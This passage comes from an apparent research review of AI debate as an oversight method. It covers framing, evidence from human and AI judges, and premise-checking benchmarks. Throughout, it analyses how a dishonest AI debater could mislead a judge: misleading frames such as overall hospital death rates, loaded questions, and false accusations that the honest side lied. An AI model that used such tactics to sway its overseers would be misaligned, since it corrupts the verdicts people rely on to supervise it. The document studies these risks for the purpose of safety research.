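Chong and Druckman explain these results in three steps. A consideration first has to be available, meaning that people know and understand it. It then has to come to mind, and mentioning it in a frame can be enough for that. Finally, people who stop to think will ask whether it is relevant. Someone who hears only one frame may never reach this last step. Competition makes people more likely to compare the frames and reject the one that seems less relevant.

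This helps an honest debater whose opponent chooses a weak frame or keeps repeating itself. The dishonest side can't win by mentioning 1.9% ten times if the judge doesn't think the figure matters. But the overall death rate is a strong frame, because it is easy to understand and seems obviously relevant to which hospital is safer. The honest debater's frame is harder to make available, because the judge has to understand how a hospital can do better with every kind of patient and still have a worse overall death rate.

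The two hospital frames also differ from free speech and public safety because they appeal to the same value. Both debaters say the judge should choose the safer hospital, but they disagree about what safety means in practice. In *Value Poaching*, Nelson, Lecheler and colleagues studied this kind of dispute in an experiment with 503 people. The topic was extreme anti-immigrant speech, and both its supporters and its opponents appealed to free expression and democracy. The frames influenced whether people thought permitting or banning the speech would uphold these values, which in turn affected how much of it they would tolerate. So agreeing on the standard in advance wouldn't prevent framing. If a debate judge announces that only patient safety counts, the Northside debater can still try to make the overall death rate the measure of safety.

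### Does it matter who speaks first?

How far framing sways people depends on how soon the answer follows. Chong and Druckman's *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010) compared people who read competing messages at the same time with people who read them days or weeks apart. Messages read at the same time tended to neutralize each other. When there was a gap, most people gave more weight to the latest message, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. A debate puts the two frames minutes apart, which should favor the side that has to respond.

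But people who evaluated each message carefully when they received it formed a firm opinion early and gave more weight to the first message. A debate judge told to weigh every statement as it arrives is more like these people, so careful judging could give an advantage to whoever sets the frame first. The messages in that experiment were far apart in time, though, and the advantage may be much weaker within a single transcript.

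A similar early effect appeared in debates among AI models but didn't last. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), the researchers had three AI agents, a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral one, discuss political topics in all six possible speaking orders. On abortion, climate change and gun violence, all three agents leaned further right in the opening statements and first rounds when the Republican had spoken first, and further left when the Democrat had. By the closing remarks, their attitudes were much the same whether a partisan agent or the neutral one had started.

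These were the participants' attitudes, and no judge had to reach a verdict. Still, they suggest that a model can't control a long exchange with other models just by going first if the others keep replying. The number of replies may matter, since a debate that ended after the opening statements would have kept the early tilt.

A source's credibility also matters. In another of Druckman's experiments, a frame about a Ku Klux Klan rally changed people's opinions when it came from the *New York Times*, but not when it came from the *National Enquirer*, a tabloid. A judge knows that both debaters want to win, so neither starts with the credibility of a respected newspaper.

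### Who gains in real debates?

Candidates in presidential debates try to control what the debate is about. In *Agenda Control in the 2008 Presidential Debates* (2013), Amber Boydstun, Rebecca Glazier and Matthew Phillips analyzed what Barack Obama and John McCain said. Although moderators and audience members asked the questions, both candidates kept steering the argument in directions that favored them through their choice of topics, which side of an issue they stressed, and changes in tone. Data on media coverage and public opinion suggested that these tactics had real effects during the campaign.

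Both men used all three tactics, so the 2008 debates can't show how a candidate would have fared against an opponent who let him set the terms. *Staying on Topic* (2014), by Vinodkumar Prabhakaran and colleagues, found that in the 2012 Republican primary debates, candidates who stood higher in the race shifted the topic less often, so changing the subject doesn't always go with being ahead. Leading candidates may have had less need to do it, because moderators tend to ask them more questions, while trailing candidates have to use whatever questions they get.

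Oxford-style debates allow a better comparison because they have winners. The audience votes on a motion before and after hearing two teams, and the team that gains more support wins. *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) analysed 108 of these debates from the American series Intelligence Squared. Each speaker gave a seven-minute opening speech and, after about half an hour of open discussion, had two minutes to conclude.

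The researchers identified each side's talking points as the 20 words that most distinguished its opening speeches from the other side's. In a debate about whether millennials "don't stand a chance", for example, one side's words included "debt" and "college", and the other's included "volunteer" and "economy". They then measured how much each side used its own words and the other side's during the discussion.

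Both sides still spent more of the discussion on their own talking points than on their opponents'. But they used their own less than in the opening speeches. The drop was slightly larger for eventual winners, though this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.08). Winners also moved further than losers from both sides' combined opening points (p = 0.05).

Winners and losers differed most clearly in how much they took up new points from their opponents. Zhang and colleagues counted words that one side introduced during the discussion and the other side then used at least twice. They found about ten such words per debate, and winners took up more of them than losers did (p < 0.01).

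This could mean that losers had more control over the discussion, since they got their opponents to talk about their points, or that winners were better at attacking what the other side said. To find out which, three readers looked at 50 of the words in context. Opponents had challenged the point in 26 cases. In the millennials debate, for instance, the winners picked up the phrase "digital natives" to argue that an earlier generation had founded the companies that made millennials digital. Opponents had supported the point in seven cases, four cases were unclear, and in the other 13 the two sides used the word for different ideas.

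So getting an opponent to discuss your point doesn't seem to win debates, at least when the opponent attacks it. That is encouraging for an honest debater facing a misleading frame, but it doesn't fit well with the physics trials, where honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack. The Oxford-style winners weren't limited to attacking, however, and both sides had already spent several minutes setting out their own case. The later physics rules similarly made both debaters open at the same time. An honest debater may be able to engage with the opponent's frame safely once the judge has heard another one.

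Counting words also can't distinguish rejecting a frame from arguing within it. An honest debater who says "the overall percentage doesn't measure safety" and one who says "4.1% is still a low percentage" both use the opponent's word, but only the first rejects the frame.

The patterns predicted winners only moderately well. A statistical model using them picked the winning side 63% of the time, or 65% when it could select the most useful measures. Predictions from audience applause and laughter were right 60% of the time, and predictions from how much each side spoke were no better than chance. *Winning on the Merits* (2017) reached 73.7% on 118 Oxford-style debates with a model that combined speakers' style with an estimate of how strong each side's arguments were. Content therefore seems to matter a good deal, as well as delivery. But the model inferred an argument's strength from which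 side won, so "strong" means persuasive to these audiences. Motions such as the one about millennials have no established correct answer to check those estimates against.

### When the question has a right answer

Most framing experiments also use questions with no correct answer, such as how tolerant to be of a rally, so researchers count it as a success when competing frames cancel out and people go back to their own values. In an AI debate, the judge has to find a fact. If the frames cancel out, the judge learns nothing and goes back to whatever they believed before the debate.

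A simple model of framing makes the difference clear. In *Framing Theory* (2007), Chong and Druckman describe an opinion as a weighted sum. Each consideration counts for or against something, and a frame changes how much weight it gets. In the hospital case, the overall death rates favor Northside (+1) and the rates for equally ill patients favor Southside (−1). If the judge gives the overall rates a weight of w and the other rates the remaining 1 − w, then

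leaning towards Northside = w × 1 + (1 − w) × (−1) = 2w − 1.

Suppose the Northside debater gets the judge to put 80% of the weight on the overall rates. The judge then leans towards Northside by 0.6. If the honest debater makes its own frame seem just as relevant, the weight w falls to 0.5 and the lean to zero. In an opinion experiment, the frames would have cancelled each other out, but in the debate the judge now thinks each hospital is better in its own way and has no basis for choosing between them.

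But once the judge has the rates for each group, the overall rates deserve no weight, because they also reflect how many high-risk patients each hospital took. The 1.9% is then no longer a reason to choose Northside, whereas free speech remains a good reason to allow a rally however dangerous the rally is. On a question of fact, the honest debater can therefore aim to defeat the opponent's frame instead of balancing it.

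To do so, it has to explain why one comparison replaces the other, preferably in a form as simple as the opponent's. If Northside had treated Southside's 200 routine and 800 high-risk patients at its own death rates, 82 of them would have died (1% of 200 plus 10% of 800), compared with the 41 who died at Southside. The judge can then compare two numbers, as with 1.9% and 4.1%, but for the same patients. A truthful frame doesn't have to be the weaker one, although somebody has to find the right way to present it.

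Nothing in the competitive experiments suggests that the accurate frame wins automatically. Chong and Druckman measured a frame's strength by asking people how persuasive it was, and in *Framing Theory* they warn that strong frames can rest on exaggerations and lies. If two frames are equally familiar and easy to understand, the accurate one may have an advantage because it survives questioning. But a dishonest debater will look for a case where the misleading frame is more familiar.

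Evidence about how framing affects judgements of fact is limited. The most famous result involving a factual estimate, Loftus and Palmer's "smashed" finding, has replicated poorly. Benjamin Hilbig's *Sad, Thus True* (2009) found that people were more inclined to believe a statistic when it was worded negatively than when the same information was worded positively. So equivalence framing can affect what people think is true as well as what they prefer. But Hilbig's participants judged the statements without an opponent to restate them.

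Research on group reasoning gives more cause for optimism. In the Wason selection task, people see four cards and choose which to turn over to test a rule such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". Most people choose cards that could confirm the rule and overlook one that could disprove it. David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) found that only 9% of students solved the task alone, but 75% of small groups solved it after discussion. Many students first looked at the problem in the wrong way and corrected their mistake through argument. Emmanuel Trouche, Emmanuel Sander and Hugo Mercier (2014) concluded that groups do well on such problems mainly because of the quality of their arguments, and less because the members who are right sound confident.

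Everyone in these groups could see the cards and check each step of the argument, and nobody was trying to hide the answer. Many debate judges lack these advantages. A judge in the hospital debate is in a similar position to the groups after seeing the full table. But in the physics dispute that Barnes imagined, the judge has to choose between conservation of energy and adding up forces without a way to see why one frame replaces the other. That judge can only weigh the frames against each other, as people do with opinions, and the more persuasive one will probably prevail.

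The opinion experiments could overstate how easily framing would sway debate judges. Participants read a short article about urban growth, on which many presumably had no firm view. They also had less reason than a debate judge to answer carefully.

On the other hand, Chong and Druckman chose from a handful of frames they had written themselves. An AI debater in training can try thousands and keep the ones that win. An improvised reply to a frame selected this way may be the weak frame in the pair, even if the reply is true.

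## What do experiments with human judges of AI debates show?

People tend to judge more accurately after a debate than after listening to a single adviser, provided the debate lasts several rounds. This is some evidence against both suspected failures, but none of the experiments was designed to test framing control or the evasion penalty. In most of them, the researchers fixed the question and its two possible answers before the debate began, so the debaters had less to frame and seldom had a reason to refuse.

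### Debates about a story the judge can't read

The early experiments used QuALITY, a reading test with hard multiple-choice questions about long texts. The debaters knew the text and the judge didn't, which imitated the gap between an expert AI system and its supervisor.

The first experiments found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people who knew a text write one argument for the correct answer and one for a wrong answer. The arguments didn't help people who hadn't read the whole text choose between the two. Later that year, in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, the team added a round of counter-arguments and again found no benefit.

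A preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues, in *Confirmation bias*, was similarly discouraging. In it, 192 people chatted with an AI model before answering difficult questions. Those who also read the model's arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who didn't. The model alone scored 75%, so people would have done at least as well by accepting its answers.

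In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, a 2023 experiment, judges were 84% accurate after debates and 74% accurate after consultancies. The debates were longer than those in the 2022 experiments. The researchers suspected that the earlier debates had been too short, because debaters who expect at most one rebuttal hardly have to defend what they say. The judges in 2022 could also look at the text for 90 seconds and may have trusted their own skimming more than the arguments.

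In the longer debates, 19 people took turns as debaters and judges, 12 of them undergraduates from New York University's debate team. The texts were science fiction stories, so judges couldn't know the answers beforehand. Debaters had 750 characters per turn, up to 250 of which could be quotations that the system marked as genuine. Judges could question the debaters every round and decided when to stop, although each extra round slightly lowered their score. The average debate lasted 2.7 rounds and revealed 3.5% of the story.

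Both debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time, partly so that the first speaker wouldn't bias the judge's view of the question. Barnes and colleagues had introduced the same precaution in the physics debates. Michael and colleagues don't compare these debates with ones in which a single side opened, so we can't tell from their results how much the precaution helped. In pilot debates, they tried leaving the judge out of the discussion. Debaters could then bait each other into repeating the same arguments, and honest debaters often stopped too early because they overestimated how convincing they had been.

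### Why judges chose the wrong answer

Michael and colleagues went through every human debate that the judge got wrong and listed the causes. The percentages they give fit a total of 24 debates, which makes it possible to work out how many debates each cause affected. A debate could have several causes, and these are the ones that bear most on framing and evasion:

| What went wrong | Share of wrong verdicts | Debates |
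| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest debater left out important evidence | 46% | 11 |
| Judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater | 38% | 9 |
| Dishonest debater played on the judge's false intuition | 29% | 7 |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 6 |
| Honest debater didn't respond to the opponent | 21% | 5 |
| Judge misread the question | 17% | 4 |
| Question had a false premise or a plainly wrong official answer | 13% | 3 |

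The seven debates in which the dishonest side played on a false intuition come closest to framing control. The Northside debater similarly relies on the natural idea that the safer hospital is the one where fewer patients die. But a judge can have a false intuition even if no debater framed the question, and the category doesn't distinguish such cases from framing control. Stopping after one round might also let a misleading frame survive, because the judge has read both sides' cases but not their objections to each other.

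The five debates in which the honest debater didn't respond to the opponent look more like cases of an evasion penalty. Michael and colleagues count the silence as the honest debater's mistake but don't record whether the point deserved a response, so a debater who sensibly ignored an irrelevant attack would be counted the same as one who had no answer. The category also excludes debaters who openly rejected a question, since rejecting it is a response.

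Other signs also suggest that silence was risky. After discussing where debates and consultancies had gone wrong, the participants advised one another to answer questions even when they weren't important. They also warned judges not to believe someone merely for engaging with them. In some debates, the dishonest side persuaded the judge that the honest side had lied. Judges usually ruled against anyone they caught in an obvious lie, so a successful false accusation greatly helped the dishonest side.

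The three debates about flawed questions show how the scoring discouraged legitimate refusal. Judges earned points for picking the answer the question's writer had marked as correct, and everyone knew this. If a question had a false premise, debaters did best by arguing about what the writer probably had in mind. An honest debater could point out the false premise, but the judge still had to choose one of the two answers and got no credit for agreeing that neither fitted.

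Michael and colleagues recognise that this wouldn't work outside an experiment, where there is no answer key and the meaning of a question depends on why someone is asking it. They warn that debaters might then persuade a judge to commit to a framing that leads to an answer against the judge's interests, a danger their experiment avoided and so did not measure.

Most of the errors look avoidable. Two judges were right in all 36 debates they judged between them, and half the judges were right at least 90% of the time. If the dishonest debaters had found a tactic that worked on everyone, it should have fooled these judges too. However, the debaters were students limited to a few hundred characters, and Michael and colleagues point out that stronger dishonest strategies may remain undiscovered.

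### Do more persuasive debaters help the judge?

GPT-4 was a worse debater than the students. In the same experiment, judges were right 78% of the time after debates between two copies of GPT-4 and 80% after consultancies with one, so adding an opponent made no measurable difference. GPT-4 repeated quotations it had already used and was poor at defending wrong answers. In consultancies, judges were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%). Because GPT-4 was so bad at deception, these results are weak evidence about framing control.

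Khan and colleagues got better debates from AI models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), where the debaters again had a text that the judge couldn't see. Human judges answered correctly 88% of the time after reading debates, compared with 60% without help, according to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on AI persuasion. Letting judges comment between rounds had little effect on their accuracy.

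Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive, for example by having a model write several arguments and keeping the one most likely to convince a judge. Judges reached more accurate verdicts when debaters were better at winning, but less accurate ones when consultants were more persuasive, because the extra persuasiveness helped wrong answers more than right ones. These comparisons used AI judges. Julian Michael says in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the AI judge believed consultants about 90% of the time, which would exaggerate the harm consultants did. He adds that later work with a better-calibrated AI judge still found that greater skill at persuasion improved accuracy in debate but not in consultancy.

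If a misleading frame had been the easiest way to win, selecting winning arguments should have made judges less accurate. It didn't, which is some of the better evidence against framing control. But the selection was mild, because the models picked among arguments they could already write, whereas training would change what they write. The honest debaters also improved along with the dishonest ones. A dispute about a story often depends on which passage someone quotes, and quotations would help less in the hospital debate, where both sides' figures are genuine.

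### Judges who start with an opinion

Before the debate, judges in the 2023 experiment had almost no opinion in 91% of cases, giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. People who supervise AI systems will often have stronger views. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports existing beliefs, could then make a misleading frame more effective when it fits the judge's views.

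*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested people with opinions about COVID-19. From 650 candidates, Rahman and colleagues selected 34 people whose views matched the scientific consensus and 34 skeptics. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had already checked against scientific articles. For each claim, they gave a first answer of true or false, then took part in three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant. They could question either debater. After quality checks, there were 448 debates and 448 consultancies:

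| Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Judges with mainstream views were 15.2 percentage points more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. Among skeptics, the difference was only 4.7 points and could be due to chance. Both groups' accuracy rose by about the same amount with debate, but only the skeptics also improved with consultancy.

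Judges with the right general view of the pandemic could still be wrong about specific claims. One example from Rahman and colleagues is the claim that homemade cloth masks block bacterial and viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. Someone who believes masks work might take this as an attack on masks in general and reject it. A dishonest debater could encourage that mistake by arguing about whether masks work, much as the Northside debater replaces the risk to a given patient with the overall death rate.

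Judges with mainstream views were especially easy to mislead in consultancies, where nobody opposed the consultant. When these judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, they ended with the right answer in only 39.5% of 76 sessions. Across all sessions they started with the right answer, they abandoned it in about 36% of consultancies and 13% of debates.

Debates clearly went wrong less often than consultancies, so framing control did not make the opponent irrelevant. But an opponent who can't remove a misleading frame might still weaken it, so the comparison rules out only a fairly extreme version of framing control.

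Rahman and colleagues also used two AI models to identify persuasion strategies. According to the models' coding, debaters presented conflicting evidence about 67% of the time, compared with 43% to 56% for consultants, and emotional appeals were rare. These results are reassuring about crude manipulation, but the coding didn't cover refusals or framing, and a misleading frame can consist entirely of evidence, like the two overall death rates.

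### When checking makes people more confident

Confirmation bias can persist even when people have time to look for evidence themselves. In their main experiment, which involved no debate, Recchia and colleagues gave each of 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knowing that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online.

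GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. The participants scored 73% or 74%, depending on the group, so even after doing research they were no more accurate than the model they were checking. After the research, they were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Several explained that they had concluded the AI was right because they found nothing to contradict it.

Half the participants also received a list of six research questions that GPT-4 had suggested to help people check its answer. The lists didn't improve participants' accuracy, and in the first of two waves, people with a list did worse than those without. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly, experts thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer. One participant described accepting GPT-4's answer after finding that each suggestion fitted it.

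These lists acted partly as a frame, because GPT-4 influenced what people treated as relevant by choosing which questions they looked into, apparently without trying to mislead anyone. In the hospital case, a judge whose list said to confirm both death rates and the number of operations would make accurate findings and still choose the wrong hospital. In a debate, an opponent has a reason to suggest different questions. This experiment had no opponent, so it shows what can happen when a frame goes unchallenged but not how well a challenge would work.

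### Correcting mistaken beliefs

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report the largest set of experiments with human judges, which had 507 participants. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. For each development, they wrote ten pairs of statements, each with one true and one false. Experts in these fields didn't check the statements.

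Participants first said what they believed about the general topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist, and roughly half were wrong. Participants then picked one of the two specific statements, saw a debate or a consultancy, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, and both wrote at the same time.

In some groups, people discussed the question with others after the debate. The researchers also worked out how groups of three would have voted:

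| Way of judging | Before | After debate or consultancy | After discussion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Majority vote of three people | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
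| Vote of three people, weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

After correction for the number of comparisons, only the gains in ordinary debate and the two kinds of voting remained statistically significant. The 57.6% is 53 correct answers from 92 people, which isn't far enough above half to rule out guessing. So debate clearly improved people's answers, but these results don't establish that it made them reliable.

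How people changed their minds is more informative. After a debate, 19 people moved from the wrong answer to the right one and four moved the other way. After a consultancy, 16 moved towards the right answer and 18 away from it. Some of the improvement in debate was to be expected, because 54 people started out wrong and only 38 right. But if the 23 people who switched had been guessing again, only about 13 or 14 would have switched to the right answer.

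Judges with a mistaken belief about the general topic went from 20.0% to 44.4% correct after a debate, and those with a correct belief went from 61.7% to 70.2%. Debate can therefore work against confirmation bias. But more than half of the judges with a mistaken belief still chose the wrong statement after the debate, so a dishonest debater who supports what the judge already believes keeps an advantage.

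Consultancy again made people more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 after debates. In the debate and discussion groups combined, people who were more confident after the debate were more often right. Those who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, compared with 61.3% for everyone, but only 27.6% of judgments reached that level of confidence.

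The AI judges gave less consistent results. With no assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information, and that many AI judges already knew the facts, while people had more to learn from the debaters.

### Each debater's frame came with the assignment

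An unusual rule limits what Carro and colleagues' experiment can show about framing. Each debater had to argue from an assigned general stance and could never concede or assume the opposite, even if it knew the stance was false. The researchers wanted to stop debaters from exploiting ambiguous wording or drifting towards the same position.

This gave each side a fixed frame. The dishonest debater couldn't switch between two meanings, as the one in the iceberg debate did, or choose the frame that made its answer look best. An honest debater had to defend the statement it received, even if it thought both statements were badly worded.

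A sample debate about US policy on supersonic flight shows what the rule prevented. The true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained the existing market. The false statement is that it supported research into such flights but gave up after concluding they weren't viable. The honest debater mentions a 1973 ban and says the supersonic airliner Concorde entered commercial service in 1976. The dishonest debater replies that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist.

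The reply disputes a presupposition of the true statement, that there was already a market. A judge who knows about Concorde can easily reject this reply. But by the honest debater's dates, the ban came three years before Concorde carried paying passengers. A dishonest debater free to choose its frame could have admitted that supersonic airliners exist, then asked which market the ban constrained in 1973. That question would have been much harder to answer, but the assigned stance ruled it out because this debater had to argue as if nobody had built reliable supersonic aircraft.

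The question about the market also complicates the idea of a legitimate refusal, because the side defending the false statement would have a reasonable objection to the wording. A judge who awarded a win for every sound objection would choose the wrong statement, but ignoring the objection would mean missing a real flaw in the official answer. Judges in this experiment had to pick one of the two statements and couldn't rule on the objection separately.

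Carro and colleagues acknowledge that fixed statements test how debate performs on average, not against an opponent looking for the judge's weakest point. The rule did make it possible to test whether what participants learned carried over to other questions. After the debate, some participants answered a different question about the same general topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as people who answered the question under debate, but this wasn't reliably better than guessing. If the effect is real, it suggests that judges form a general picture of the topic as well as a verdict, so a misleading frame could also affect their later answers.

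### Do more judges help?

The voting results look impressive, but the members of each group never voted together. The researchers took 216 people who had judged debates individually, put those who had seen the same debate into 72 groups of three, and counted their answers as votes. This method avoids judges influencing one another and benefits from differences in their errors.

But voting amplifies whatever tendency the judges share. If three independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 64.8% of the time. If each is right 44% of the time, their majority is right 41% of the time. The groups in the experiment followed this pattern. Groups in which most members had been right about the general topic chose the correct statement 83.3% of the time after the debate, compared with 41.7% for groups in which most had been wrong.

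A jury would therefore protect against a frame that misleads one person in three, but would do worse than a single judge if the frame misled most people. Framing the hospital debate around the overall death rate could easily mislead most people. Giving confident votes more weight helps when confident judges are more often right, as they were here, but a simple and familiar statistic may make people confident for the wrong reason.

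When judges discussed the debates in groups, their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Each group had two to four people, who talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Discussion could help if, for example, one judge noticed that Southside takes sicker patients and explained this to the others. But unlike the groups solving the Wason card task, these judges couldn't check each step themselves and had to rely on what the debaters had told them about unfamiliar subjects.

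### Who could ask and who could refuse?

The experiments differ in who could ask questions, but in all of them the main question was already settled:

| Experiment | Who chose the main question | Room to dispute its wording | Questions from judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short debates, 2022 | Researchers, from a reading test | Little, with answers chosen in advance | No |
| Student debaters, 2023 | Researchers, from a reading test | Free text, but the official answer decided the score | Every round |
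| More persuasive AI debaters, 2024 | Researchers, from a reading test | Two assigned answers | Comments in some debates |
| COVID-19 claims, 2025 | Researchers, from expert-checked claims | Free text, but only "true" or "false" could win | Every round |
| Science topics, 2026 | Researchers, who wrote the statements | Free text within an assigned stance | Only in consultancies |

The judges who asked questions wanted to find the right answer, so they might have included a false premise by accident but had no reason to do so on purpose. Debaters could ask each other questions in their free text, but no cross-examination rule obliged the other side to answer. In most of these experiments, a debater could have used the hospital debater's trick of asking a loaded question and then complaining when the opponent refused to answer it, but nobody counted how often this happened.

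The experiments by Michael, Rahman and Carro and their colleagues also did not vary how debaters responded to a false premise. To measure the penalty for evasion, the researchers could have shown judges two versions of the same debate, one in which the honest debater rejected a loaded question and one in which the honest debater answered a fair one. To measure the effect of framing, they could have run a similar comparison in which one version let a debater open alone with a misleading breakdown. Without such comparisons, we cannot tell how many of the wrong verdicts were due to either failure.

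Asking more questions doesn't seem to improve judgment by itself. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people consulted an AI model about factual questions. People sent an average of 5.6 messages in conversations that ended in a wrong answer and 4.5 in those that ended in a right one. Harder questions probably led to longer conversations, so the extra messages may not have caused the errors, but they evidently weren't enough to make up for the difficulty.

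When someone at Michael's talk asked whether debate would teach AI systems to manipulate people, he suggested that judges could accept arguments only from debaters who are clearly acting in good faith, with the opponent helping to enforce the rules. That could discourage deliberate evasion, but it could also hurt an honest debater, because the opponent gains by reporting a legitimate refusal as a violation.

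### What good accuracy can rule out

In the 2023 experiment, judges scored 84%. Michael and colleagues estimate that even excellent judges would have scored only about 92.5%, because some of the official answers were doubtful. Avoidable errors of all kinds therefore lowered the judges' score by about 8.5 percentage points, and framing control and the evasion penalty can hardly have lowered it by more than that. This is fairly strong evidence that neither failure was common in these debates between skilled students about short stories.

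Judges in other experiments made many more errors, so framing could have misled them much more often. Judges of the COVID-19 debates were wrong 30% of the time, and judges of the science debates 42% of the time. Many of them were wrong before the debate as well, so these error rates aren't evidence that framing was to blame.

An average can also hide a tactic that works very well on a few questions. Suppose judges are right 90% of the time when no good misleading frame exists, but only 30% of the time when one does. If 10% of the questions have such a frame, overall accuracy is 84% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3), the same as in the student debates. If half do, accuracy falls to 60%. A score of 84% would then depend more on the choice of questions than on how well judges resist framing.

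Reading tests probably contain few such questions, since test writers try to make the answer clear to anyone who has read the text carefully. Questions about which hospital is safer, whether a policy worked or what an experiment implies give a debater much more choice over what to compare. These are closer to the questions people would want help with from AI systems that know more than they do.

Average accuracy is even weaker evidence about the evasion penalty. If honest debaters seldom faced a loaded question, judges who would punish every refusal to answer could be just as accurate as judges who would excuse justified refusals.

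## Do AI judges accept loaded premises and mark down refusals?

AI judges often accept false premises, although some models reject most of the crude ones. Models can also detect many evasive replies. It is much less clear whether an AI judge would excuse an honest debater for refusing to answer a loaded question, because most research on refusals concerns models that decline harmful requests.

These habits matter because training a debater takes a very large number of verdicts, so the judge is usually a language model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) estimates that 976 debates about programming problems cost $58 in computing charges, or about six cents each. Paying people to read that many transcripts would cost far more. But if one model gives all the verdicts, its biases affect every reward.

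### Do models challenge false premises?

*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested AI models on about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. Each claim was presented in five versions, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations supporting the claim. An AI grader, which closely matched human graders on a sample, recorded whether each answer agreed with the claim, disagreed or stayed neutral.

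The researchers also varied how much reasoning the models wrote out before answering. In each cell of this table, the first figure is for little or no reasoning and the second for more:

| Model | False claims it disagreed with | Partly true claims it stayed neutral on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 45.1% → 58.1% | 25.7% → 7.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 54.7% → 67.2% | 6.7% → 8.7% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 59.7% → 66.3% | 5.1% → 7.1% |
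| GPT-5 Mini | 63.3% → 68.3% | 22.1% → 17.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.6% → 73.2% | 18.5% → 5.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% → 73.7% | 4.4% → 3.9% |

Even with more reasoning, the models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims. For the strongest wording, the range was 37% to 70%. The higher figures probably overstate the danger in a debate, because a model that writes the article a user demands may only be following instructions, and nobody instructs a judge to support either side.

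The second column is more worrying for framing control, because misleading frames are often half-truths, like the comparison of overall death rates. The models rarely stayed neutral on partly true claims, and reasoning made several of them even more likely to take a side.

Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 answers in which two of the models had supported false claims. In 57% of them, the model's written reasoning expressed doubt. The model usually then made small mistakes while collecting evidence for the claim, built on them, and ended with a confident answer. The researchers suspect that models assume the user wants agreement. A debate judge has less reason to assume this, since the loaded question comes from one contestant and is addressed to the other, but it can still go wrong if it doesn't know the facts.

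According to *MultiHoax* (2025), recent models easily handle the simple false premises that defeated earlier ones, so its questions require several steps to see what is wrong. Another recent test, BullshitBench v2, uses 100 questions that combine real technical terms from fields such as law, medicine and physics into nonsense. Arena, a website that compares AI models, reports how often each model clearly rejected the question:

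| Model | Clear rejections |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2% |

Newer models may do better. Models from different developers vary so much that the choice of judge matters a great deal, and general ability is a poor guide to that choice. More reasoning didn't reliably help either, and it made the results worse for several model families. Arena suggests that reasoning training teaches models to solve whatever problem they receive, so the extra effort goes into answering the question rather than checking whether it deserved an answer.

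The scores also depend on how models phrase their objections. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique on a personal website, argues that the benchmark rewards both detecting nonsense and flatly refusing to engage with it. A model that points out problems but still engages with the premise counts only as a partial success. Some low-scoring models may therefore be better at detecting nonsense than their scores suggest.

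### Checking premises without an answer key

Rejecting more premises doesn't necessarily make a judge better. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) tested methods that extract a question's presuppositions and check each one. The methods that did better on questions with false presuppositions tended to do worse on normal questions, because their weak fact-checking also rejected true presuppositions. Sathyanathan and colleagues found a similar trade-off in Qwen 3 8B. When it used reasoning, it rejected more false claims, but its accuracy on true claims fell from 76.8% to 69.8%.

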